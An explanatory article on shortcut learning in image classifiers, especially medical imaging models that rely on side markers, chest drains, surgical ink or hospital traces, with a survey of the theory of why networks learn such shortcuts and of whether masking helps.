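# Shortcut learning in image classifiers, and whether masking prevents it

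## What is a shortcut, and how do proxy data create one?

Shortcut learning is a common fault of image classifiers, the programs that sort pictures into categories such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The classifier gives right answers on the pictures its makers collected, but it relies on a feature they did not mean it to use and fails when that feature changes. Chest X-rays, for instance, carry a small letter, L or R, that marks the patient's side. When DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, swapped these markers between an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and an X-ray of someone without the disease, the classifier's estimate moved with the marker, even though the lungs in the two pictures had not changed.

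One remedy is masking, which hides the letter, or everything except the lungs, before the image enters the network. Whether masking works depends a good deal on how the shortcut arose.

### Training and testing

A classifier of this kind is a neural network: a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, which takes in the pixels of an image and puts out a probability *p*, say that the patient has pneumonia. Training needs many images, each with a label *y* that is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for its absence. A loss function then puts a price on every prediction. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one image is

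loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

If the label is 1, the loss is about 0.11 for an output of 0.9 and about 2.30 for an output of 0.1. Software adjusts the classifier's weights a little at a time to lower the average loss over the training images. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained pneumonia classifiers this way on X-rays from American hospitals.

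The formula contains only *p* and *y*, so it has no term for where in the image the evidence lay or whether a radiologist would accept it. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that a network learning to tell landbirds from waterbirds gets pictures and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. Nothing in this training rules out classifying the bird by the water behind it.

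*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an experiment in which the proxy matches the label perfectly in the training data. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. The training set held 1,152 X-rays, 576 with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither. A perfect drain detector and a perfect collapsed-lung detector have the same loss on this data, so the labels don't favour either one.

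Further training does not help if the new images carry the same cue. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) studies networks whose components, called attention heads, each give some patches of an image more weight than others. In a network trained only on ordinary photographs, one head focused on the top-left corner, where hospitals stamp text, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After full training on X-rays, it still did so in 121 of those 123. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the text correlates with how common the disease is at each institution, so the loss never penalises a rule that uses it. That is plausible, but they did not show that the text affects any diagnosis. When they switched the head off in a diagnostic network, predictions changed about as often on the affected images (4.9%) as on the others (5.2%). They interpret this as a sign that other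 heads carry the same information, but it is equally consistent with a diagnosis that never depended on the text.

Developers test a classifier by shuffling the images, setting some aside, and scoring the network on those. This detects a network that has memorised its training images, but it cannot detect a shortcut, because shuffling leaves the cue in both sets. If the letter goes with the label in the training set, it also does in the test set, and a classifier that relies on the letter may well score higher than one that relies on the lungs.

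Classifiers are usually scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can score lower on an external test, which uses data from a source that contributed nothing to training, such as another hospital. One network that Zech and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospital systems it had learned from, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

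### Where shortcuts sit among the possible rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, including the real world. Steinmann and colleagues build on this definition. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate it with a toy problem in which a small network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the experimenters put the shapes in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the images by position.

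At least three rules would have solved the original problem. A classifier could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules by which images they classify correctly. Most conceivable rules, such as "star if any pixel is white", fail even on the training images. Some rules fit the training images but fail on any new picture, which is ordinary overfitting. Others, including shape, pixel count and position, also solve a test set from the same source, so a standard benchmark can't distinguish between them. Telling the intended solution from the shortcuts requires images that differ systematically from the training data, with the sizes or positions scrambled.

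People choose which features a classifier is intended to use, and the training data do not contain that choice. Steinmann and colleagues note that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage the misleading one.

The intended signal is the property of the image that the classifier is meant to use, such as the cloudy patch that pneumonia causes in a lung. A spurious feature is a property that is correlated with the label in the training data but is not a sign of what the label names. The region of interest is the part of the image where people expect the intended signal to be, such as the lungs for pneumonia. Spurious features often lie outside that region, as the side marker does, but some can lie inside it, such as a chest drain that runs across the lung. People cannot see some spurious features. *Localising Shortcut Learning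 in Pixel Space* (2025) lists subtle traces of a patient's sex, age or race among the known cues.

### Clever Hans and the other names

In the early 1900s, a horse called Hans drew crowds in Germany by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. A commission examined him in 1904 and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans had been watching people, who tensed as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when he reached it. His owner didn't know he was giving Hans a cue, and no number of correct answers could have revealed it as long as Hans could see a questioner who knew the answer.

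Machine learning borrowed the name "Clever Hans", and the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* applies it to cases ranging from image backgrounds to sensor noise. Other researchers call the problem spurious correlations, confounding, dataset bias, artefacts or hidden stratification. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) rightly points out that having so many terms makes related work hard to find.

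In the terminology of Steinmann and colleagues, a spurious correlation is a correlation in the data between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation, and Clever Hans behaviour is another name for this. Bias is a much broader term that covers unfairness to groups of people as well as the skewed sampling and faulty measurement that put spurious correlations into data. Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate although neither causes the other. Many machine-learning papers use the word for the spurious feature itself, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against.

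In the pneumonia example, each hospital has its own style of side marker and, because its patients differ, its own rate of pneumonia. The hospital is therefore the confounder, the marker is a spurious feature, and predicting pneumonia from the marker is a shortcut. The distinction is useful because masking the marker removes one trace of the hospital but does not remove the confounder.

### From proxy data to shortcuts

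The people who build a medical classifier want it to judge future patients as a good doctor would. They have no data of exactly that kind, so they use proxy data, which are images and labels that stand in for those patients and the doctor's judgement. Where the proxy data differ from what they stand in for, an irrelevant feature can become tied to the label because of where the images came from, how they were labelled, or which patients were chosen. Geirhos and colleagues warn that a high score on a dataset means little once the dataset stops reflecting the ability that people want to measure.

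A single hospital may not have enough cases of a disease, so researchers pool collections from different sources. In the worst case, all the positives come from one collection and all the negatives from another, as in many of the early COVID-19 datasets that DeGrave and colleagues criticised. Every difference between the collections then predicts the label perfectly.

A milder imbalance can also create a shortcut. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% had a pneumonia label, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Their network reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. Much of the network's apparent skill came from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's.

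They then tested the effect of the imbalance directly. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, and varied only the share of cases that came from each system.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC, same two hospital systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

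The internal score rises as the imbalance grows, but the gain does not carry over to Indiana. It is harder to say whether the imbalance made the networks perform worse there or only inflated their internal scores, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. The network trained on the full pooled data scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on one hospital system alone (0.725 and 0.756), though again within the margins of error. So pooling is not bad in itself, but it makes the internal test useless for predicting how the network will perform elsewhere.

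Labels can also create a shortcut. Radiologists rarely relabel 100,000 X-rays, so a language-processing program extracts the labels from their written reports. Zech and colleagues' program for Mount Sinai counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist had explicitly raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the NIH labels. Two identical X-rays could therefore get different labels at the two hospitals, so identifying the hospital can help a network predict the label.

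A shortcut can also arise when the labels are correct, if the treatment is easier to see in the image than the disease. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that 80% of the positive cases in a collapsed-lung classifier's test set already had a chest drain. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure hides the weaker performance on patients without a drain, who are the ones in danger.

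More recent models still have the problem, though its size varies. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a medical model that had learned from both images and text, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. Their drain labels were unreliable. Of five X-rays they inspected by eye, three showed a drain despite being labelled "no drain". *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a general-purpose model on separating normal from abnormal chest X-rays, and found that one of the model's top concepts was wiring. This meant pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

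An external test is of limited use against this sort of shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations introduced by data collection from correlations that exist in the world. The correlation with side-marker style comes from data collection and will usually disappear at a new hospital. But doctors everywhere put drains into patients with collapsed lungs, so a classifier that relies on drains will still score well there.

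Finally, the classifier may be trained on different kinds of patients from those it will serve. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were taken with portable machines at the bedsides of patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. A network can then learn that a portable X-ray means a sick patient, which is true on the ward but doesn't help it tell one outpatient from another.

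Even images from a single hospital can contain a shortcut. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of the portable X-rays from the inpatient wards had a pneumonia label, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. A network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues learned why only when they later looked through the images by hand. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours and distinctive text. Another 100,000 X-rays from the same two departments would have had the same differences.

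## Why do networks learn the shortcut instead of the intended signal?

A network may learn a shortcut because the shortcut is the best rule for its training data. Suppose half the patients in a set of X-rays have a disease. The side marker agrees with the label in 95% of the images, and the visible sign of the disease agrees with it in 85%. Suppose also that the two cues are independent given the label, so among patients with the same label, the marker is equally likely to be wrong whether the sign is right or wrong.

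The best classifier weights each cue by its log-odds of being right. The marker's weight is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and the sign's is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. When the cues conflict, the marker's weight is larger by 1.21, which corresponds to a 77% chance that the marker is right. When they agree, the chance that both are right is 99%. The classifier therefore always gives the answer the marker indicates, and the sign only changes its confidence.

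This classifier is right for 95% of patients at the hospitals that supplied the data, and for 50% wherever the marker is unrelated to the label. A classifier that used only the sign would be right for 85% in both places, but its average cross-entropy loss on the training data would be 0.42, against 0.14 for the classifier that follows the marker. Minimising the training loss can therefore require learning the shortcut, and a better training algorithm won't change that. Avoiding the shortcut then requires different data, or information from outside the data, such as a mask.

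The Bayes-optimal classifier is the one that makes the fewest errors possible on a given kind of data. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that common explanations of shortcut learning assume this classifier uses the shortcut, as it does here. In many tasks it doesn't, yet networks often learn the shortcut anyway. For example, the colour of the hair in a photograph settles whether the label should be "blond", so the person's sex adds nothing. Similarly, if the sign of disease were right in 97% of the X-rays, its weight would be 3.48 and the best classifier would follow it whenever it conflicted with the shortcut.

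### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, so the 95% and 85% above are predictivities. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

To vary predictivity and availability independently, they made each artificial example from two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended signal. Each number's sign matched the label with a chosen probability, which set its predictivity. They then multiplied each number by a chosen factor, which set its availability, and added the result to a 100-number input along its own random direction. A shortcut with 64 times the signal's factor moves the input 64 times as far.

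Because some reliance on the shortcut can be optimal, each network's decisions were compared with those of the best classifier for the same data. The difference, called the shortcut bias, runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the network relies on the shortcut as much as the best classifier does.

When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough gap in availability, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the signal. This bias grew with the number of layers. A linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, was nearly unbiased, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units, such as ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, was enough to create a bias.

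In images, larger features were more available to the network. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the network was also far more sensitive to the background than a Bayes-optimal classifier would have been. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat.

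One explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of very wide networks. Such a network behaves as if it classified a new image by comparing it with every training image, using a fixed measure of similarity called the kernel. The kernel can be split into separate patterns, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. With a squared-error loss, the error that remains on a pattern with eigenvalue λ after time *t* is proportional to e^(−ηλ*t*), where η is the learning rate. When the network has removed 99% of the error on one pattern, it has removed only 37% on a pattern with a tenth of the eigenvalue.

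Hermann and colleagues then calculated how sensitive the learned rule is to each feature. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are equal, whatever the availabilities. In a ReLU network, the feature with the larger product *a*μ has more influence, where *a* is its availability and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. For predictivities of 85% and 90%, μ is 1.04 and 1.28, so the less predictive cue has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as available as the other. The proof covers two-layer networks of unlimited width, replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, and assumes that examples of the same class hardly vary. It gives only the direction of the bias, so even if a bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks, it may sometimes be too small to matter.

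### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be hard to use because the rule it requires is complicated. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), studies simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a boundary between the classes needs. The boundary needs one piece if all positives have high values of the feature and all negatives have low ones, and four if positives and negatives alternate in five bands.

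Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature, which separated the classes at a single threshold, and many banded features, which needed several thresholds because the classes alternated along them. Each feature alone predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the banded features between examples left the predictions unchanged, even when there were 249 of them, while shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance. They repeated the experiment with images that showed a handwritten zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

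A network can ignore the trucks without losing accuracy as long as the digit is a perfect cue. Shah and colleagues therefore made the simple feature right only 95% of the time and left the banded features, now with seven bands, perfect. Networks trained on the banded features alone reached 100% accuracy, so they were large enough and had enough data to learn them. With the simple feature added, accuracy on new examples fell to about 95%, and the shuffling test indicated that the networks used only the simple feature. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and other training settings didn't help.

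Their proof covers much less than these experiments. It applies to a network with one hidden layer and to data with two perfectly predictive features, one single-cut and one three-band. Only the first layer's weights change, and training stops after a number of steps that does not grow with the number of inputs, *d*. At that point the weight on the single-cut feature is roughly √*d* times the weight on the three-band one. The theorem doesn't rule out that the network would learn to use the three-band feature with longer training. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) objected that such results relied on partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They gave one and showed the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

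Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that finds it in networks with random weights, before any training, and attributes it to the architecture, particularly units such as the ReLU. The training algorithm also has some effect. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, an algorithm that learns different features at a more even pace. The task was to classify handwritten digits in images with a spurious pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. A bias towards the dominant feature is therefore harmful only when that feature is the wrong one.

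### The argument from cross-entropy

Puli and colleagues argue that the loss function favours shortcuts even in a linear model. Each of their inputs had 300 numbers: the label itself, a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was scaled to be ten times as large, and 298 numbers of random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹. On new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it got fewer than 40% right, although using the first number alone would have given a perfect score.

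One explanation is based on the margin, which is the model's output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). A larger margin means a more confident right answer. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, and gradient descent can always lower it a little by enlarging the margins. Earlier mathematical work had proved that, in a linear model that can classify all its training data correctly, this process leads to the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

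The shortcut's larger scale lets the model rely on it with a smaller weight. If the shortcut is ten times the scale of the signal, a weight of 0.1 on it gives a margin of 1 to the 90% of examples that fit it, while the signal needs a weight of 1 for the same margin. The shortcut gets the other 10% wrong, but the model can memorise those examples from their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut has more influence than the signal when these exceptions make up less than a tenth of the examples, the noise has enough dimensions for the model to memorise the exceptions, and the shortcut's scale is large enough. This can happen even when the model has no more weights than examples, so the common explanation that networks are too large doesn't account for the result.

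When there are fewer input dimensions than examples, a model that gives every example exactly the same margin provably must rely on the signal alone. This result motivated loss functions that rise again once a margin passes a threshold, which reduced shortcut learning on several image and text tasks.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, correct this account. They analyse linear networks on data that fall into clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. If the clusters lie at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction of a cluster that holds a share π of the examples is

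*w* = π*m* / (σ² + π*m*²),

where *m* is the distance of the cluster's centre from zero and σ² is the variance within clusters. Take *m* = 1 and shares of 95% and 5%. If σ² is 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, so the larger cluster has about ten times the influence. If σ² is zero, both weights are 1 and the imbalance has no effect.

The formula is for squared-error loss, which already penalises margins that are too large. Lim and colleagues show that cross-entropy with an ever stronger penalty on large outputs leads to the same solution. Controlling the margin therefore doesn't always remove the shortcut, and maximising the margin can't be the only cause of shortcut learning. This is consistent with the theorem of Puli and colleagues, which assumes that the signal is an exact copy of the label, so a linear model can give every example the same margin. Lim and colleagues allow the examples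 to vary around their cluster centres, which is closer to real images.

The three groups also appear to disagree about linear models, which Hermann and colleagues found nearly unbiased. The data probably explain the difference. Hermann and colleagues used inputs that contained only the two features, so a linear model had no noise it could use to memorise the exceptions, and their theory assumed almost no variation within a class. Lim and colleagues call that assumption risky. Nonlinearity therefore seems sufficient for a shortcut bias but not necessary.

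### Exceptions and the amount of data

How far a network can recover from an early shortcut depends on the images in which the shortcut fails. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on an image is proportional to the gap between the output *p* and the label *y*. At the start, *p* is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. Once the shortcut has raised *p* to 0.99 on an image with the label 1, the gap is 0.01, and that image contributes fifty times less to learning anything else. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. The stronger one feature is, the less the network responds to another. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses this to explain why networks that classify textures can rely on a few low-frequency features (broad, smooth variations across the image) even though fine detail predicts the label better.

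*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) traces this process throughout the training of a two-layer ReLU network. The signal is whether two inputs differ, which can't be determined from either input alone. The shortcut is a third input that agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. The network learns the shortcut first, at an exponential rate, and the shortcut's growth then suppresses the signal. After seeing as many examples as it would need to learn the signal without the shortcut, the network has close to 100% accuracy on examples that fit the shortcut and close to zero on the exceptions.

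The proof requires that the share of exceptions shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest that if the share stays fixed, the network can learn the signal later. Some hidden units then carry the signal while others still carry the shortcut.

For a simplified network with a single unit, they calculate that the shortcut's contribution first settles at ln[(1 − λ)/λ]. With 5% exceptions (λ = 0.05), that is 2.94, the weight of the marker in the opening example. The signal then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln[(1 − λ)/λ], which is 0.28 for 5% exceptions, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. The rate approaches zero as the exceptions disappear, and there are no exceptions in a training set where every collapsed lung has a drain and no healthy lung does.

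*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. This description includes a rule and the corrections for its errors. The rule's length is fixed, but the length of the corrections grows with the number of images. Suppose a shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs 0.2 bits of corrections per image, while the intended rule takes 5,000 bits and needs no corrections. The shortcut then gives the shorter description below 20,000 images, and the intended rule gives the shorter one above that.

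But more data can also make a network switch to a shortcut. If a complicated spurious feature predicts the training labels better than the intended signal does, its better predictions will outweigh its complexity once the dataset is large enough, and the network will learn it. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on handwritten digits to which they added a colour (a simple shortcut) and a watermark from a bank of patterns that the network had to memorise (a complicated one). With more images, networks switched from the colour to the digit in one experiment, and from the digit to the watermark in another. Across their experiments, the predicted and actual dataset sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

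The theory assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features, and one artificial benchmark is weak evidence for a general law. Still, the watermark is worryingly similar to a problem in medical imaging, where a scanner can leave many faint traces that together identify the hospital.

### Larger models and more pretraining

Neither a larger network nor more training would help in the marker example, because they can only bring the classifier closer to the best one for its data, which follows the marker. Where the intended signal would be enough to classify the images, the theories' predictions are mixed. Hermann and colleagues found more bias in deeper networks, and the background still influenced networks that had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Marty and colleagues expect pretraining on varied images to help, because the network then needs fewer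 new examples to learn a complicated rule.

Before 2025, the evidence mostly favoured pretraining. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet, and those pretrained on a larger version of it, were generally less vulnerable to spurious features. The pretrained networks lost part of this gain when they were trained further on the smaller version. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares 89 models and finds that they tended to struggle with the same classes. The accuracy lost when spurious features were absent had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, so the choice of classes mattered a good deal whichever model was used.

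CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, differed most from the others but was still sensitive to the background. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and a related model trained on only 12 million pairs was less sensitive to the background. The number of images does not seem to be the deciding factor. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested the size of the training set, the use of captions and the loss function as explanations for CLIP's robustness, and ruled out all three, which left the choice of images.

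The effect of model size also depends on training. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) measures worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, such as waterbirds on land. Larger models generally scored higher if they had suitable pretraining and were finetuned with balanced classes. Otherwise, extra size could lower worst-group accuracy.

More recent studies find partial improvement. In *From What to How* (2025), larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at telling true members of a class from images that only contained a spurious feature. CLIP still did poorly on images containing text, so it may also do poorly on X-rays with printed markers. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot fully explain CLIP's errors on a benchmark of animals in unusual places, so some of the measured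 failures may have other causes.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about images on 124 spurious patterns, and found that even the best models of the time frequently relied on them. The general-purpose model that associated wiring with abnormal X-rays in 2026 is a later example. Further training on synthetic examples made the models in the *SpuriVerse* experiments more robust, even to spurious patterns the training hadn't covered, but lowered their overall performance.

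## What have medical imaging classifiers been found to use?

A network may be able to detect a feature in an image without using it for the diagnosis. For example, if researchers can train a second network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, the image contains that information, but the diagnostic network may not use it. To show that the diagnosis depends on the hospital, researchers have to change the image or the training data and check whether the diagnosis changes too. Many medical studies instead compare a classifier's scores for patients with and without the feature. A difference can point to a shortcut, but the two groups may also differ in other ways.

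### Markers, text and borders

During the first year of the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that these networks relied on shortcuts, so they built a dataset like the ones the other groups had used. The positives were 408 X-rays of 262 patients, taken from figures in scientific papers and websites. The negatives were 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center. They trained a DenseNet-121, a common type of image network, on this dataset and tested the network on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

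The network did very well on new images from its own dataset but lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish images. A nearly perfect classifier that lost half of its advantage over guessing would have an AUC of about 0.75. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, also reports a loss of half in its account of the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

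DeGrave and colleagues tested whether something other than a shortcut could explain the network's lower score at new hospitals. The network might have been too complex, but two simpler models also scored lower there. The positive X-rays might also have differed in how visibly they showed the disease. Journals tend to print X-rays in which COVID-19 is visible, whereas the Spanish patients only had to have a positive laboratory test, and their lungs could look normal. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

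Attribution maps show how much each part of an image contributed to a classifier's output. For COVID-19 detection, the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the side markers, as well as arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the COVID-19-positive images. They also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19.

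They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network edits images and another is trained to distinguish the edited images from real ones, to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The GAN changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the edited images the opposite diagnosis, so they must have relied on something the GAN had changed. But because the GAN altered the lungs and the markers together, this experiment can't separate their effects.

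DeGrave and colleagues measured how the marker swap mentioned earlier, between one positive and one negative X-ray, changed the log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the estimated probability of COVID-19. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The log-odds of the positive X-ray fell by 5.63, and the reported p-value implies that none of the random patches lowered it by more. The log-odds of the negative X-ray rose by 13.85, and only four of the random patches raised it by more.

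These changes divide the classifier's odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive X-ray and multiply them by about a million for the negative one. If the classifier had put the chance of COVID-19 in the negative X-ray at one in a million, the new marker alone would have raised it to about 50%. If it had put the chance in the positive X-ray at 99.9%, losing the marker would have lowered it to 78%, still a positive diagnosis. The figures come from a single pair of X-rays, which is enough to prove that the marker can have a very large effect but not to estimate how many diagnoses it would change.

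Chance also affects which cues a network learns. The team therefore audited hundreds of small variations on one representative network, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

A similar experiment tested the patient's position. The shoulders tended to be at the upper border of the image in positive X-rays and slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulders and collarbones of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised its log-odds by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. Erasing every printed letter would leave this cue in place, because it is part of the patient's body.

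DeGrave and colleagues expected fewer shortcuts in data from a single region, so they also trained networks on the Valencian X-rays, which one research team had published. These networks did well on new images from the same dataset but poorly on images from the American one. Coming from the same region was evidently not enough to make the positive and negative collections alike, since the negatives came from one hospital, the positives came from several, and the two collections covered different years.

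These networks probably harmed few patients. The Allen School reports that at least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though it was unclear whether doctors used it for diagnosis or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Ink and scale bars on skin

Unlike the COVID-19 networks, one skin cancer classifier had been approved as a medical device in Europe. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether violet surgical ink affected this classifier. Surgeons mark the skin with this ink before operating, so it may be more common around moles that a doctor already finds suspicious.

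The test used three sets of images with 130 moles and melanomas in each. Ink raised the share of harmless moles that the classifier mistook for melanoma from roughly 16% to 54%. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* notes that adding the ink can reverse the classifier's answer. This is direct evidence that the classifier relied on the ink, even though it had market approval and, according to Winkler and colleagues, had learned from more than 120,000 images.

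If ink raises the estimated chance of melanoma, false alarms are most likely for moles that a doctor has already marked. The classifier then appears to confirm the doctor's suspicion when it may only be responding to the ink.

Scale bars, the small rulers in many skin photographs, allow an even better controlled experiment because software can add them to a finished picture. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues tested a market-approved classifier on seven sets of images of the same 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, either without a scale bar or with bars from different manufacturers. Since the skin is identical in every set, any difference in the classifier's answers between sets must come from the scale bar.

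### Traces of the hospital and the scanner

Images from different hospitals still differ after the visible markers are removed. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to remove many of the known cues before training a network to tell COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. They avoided images from journals and used only frontal views, in files as close to the raw data as they could get. They also cropped each X-ray to a rectangle around the lungs to remove the letters, dates and arrows near the corners.

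A network trained on COVID-19 images from a German hospital and pneumonia images from the NIH had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those two sources, but 0.38 on images from other sources. Ben Ahmed and colleagues rightly treat the perfect score as a warning, because probably no one could separate the two diseases perfectly from the lungs alone.

This is worse than guessing, because the patient with COVID-19 got a lower score than the patient with another pneumonia in 62% of pairs. Presumably, some trait of the German images was more common among the new pneumonia images than among the new COVID-19 images, so the shortcut tended to give the pneumonia images higher scores.

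They then repeated the experiment with both classes from the Valencia region. The AUC was 0.96 on new images from the same sources and 0.63 on images from elsewhere. Using more similar sources therefore reduced the problem but did not remove it, which agrees with what DeGrave and colleagues found.

The network trained with Spanish COVID-19 images recognised 88% of the COVID-19 cases from a hospital in Arkansas, while the one trained with German images recognised 68%. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suggest that some spurious features of the Spanish images may also occur in the Arkansas images. The first network may equally have learned more about the disease from the Spanish images than the second did from the German ones.

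Retraining can also improve a network's accuracy without making clear which features it uses. After further training on 80 images per class from two other sources, the German–NIH network became more accurate on those sources. Attribution maps were inconclusive, so the network may have learned signs of the disease or only the traits of the new sources.

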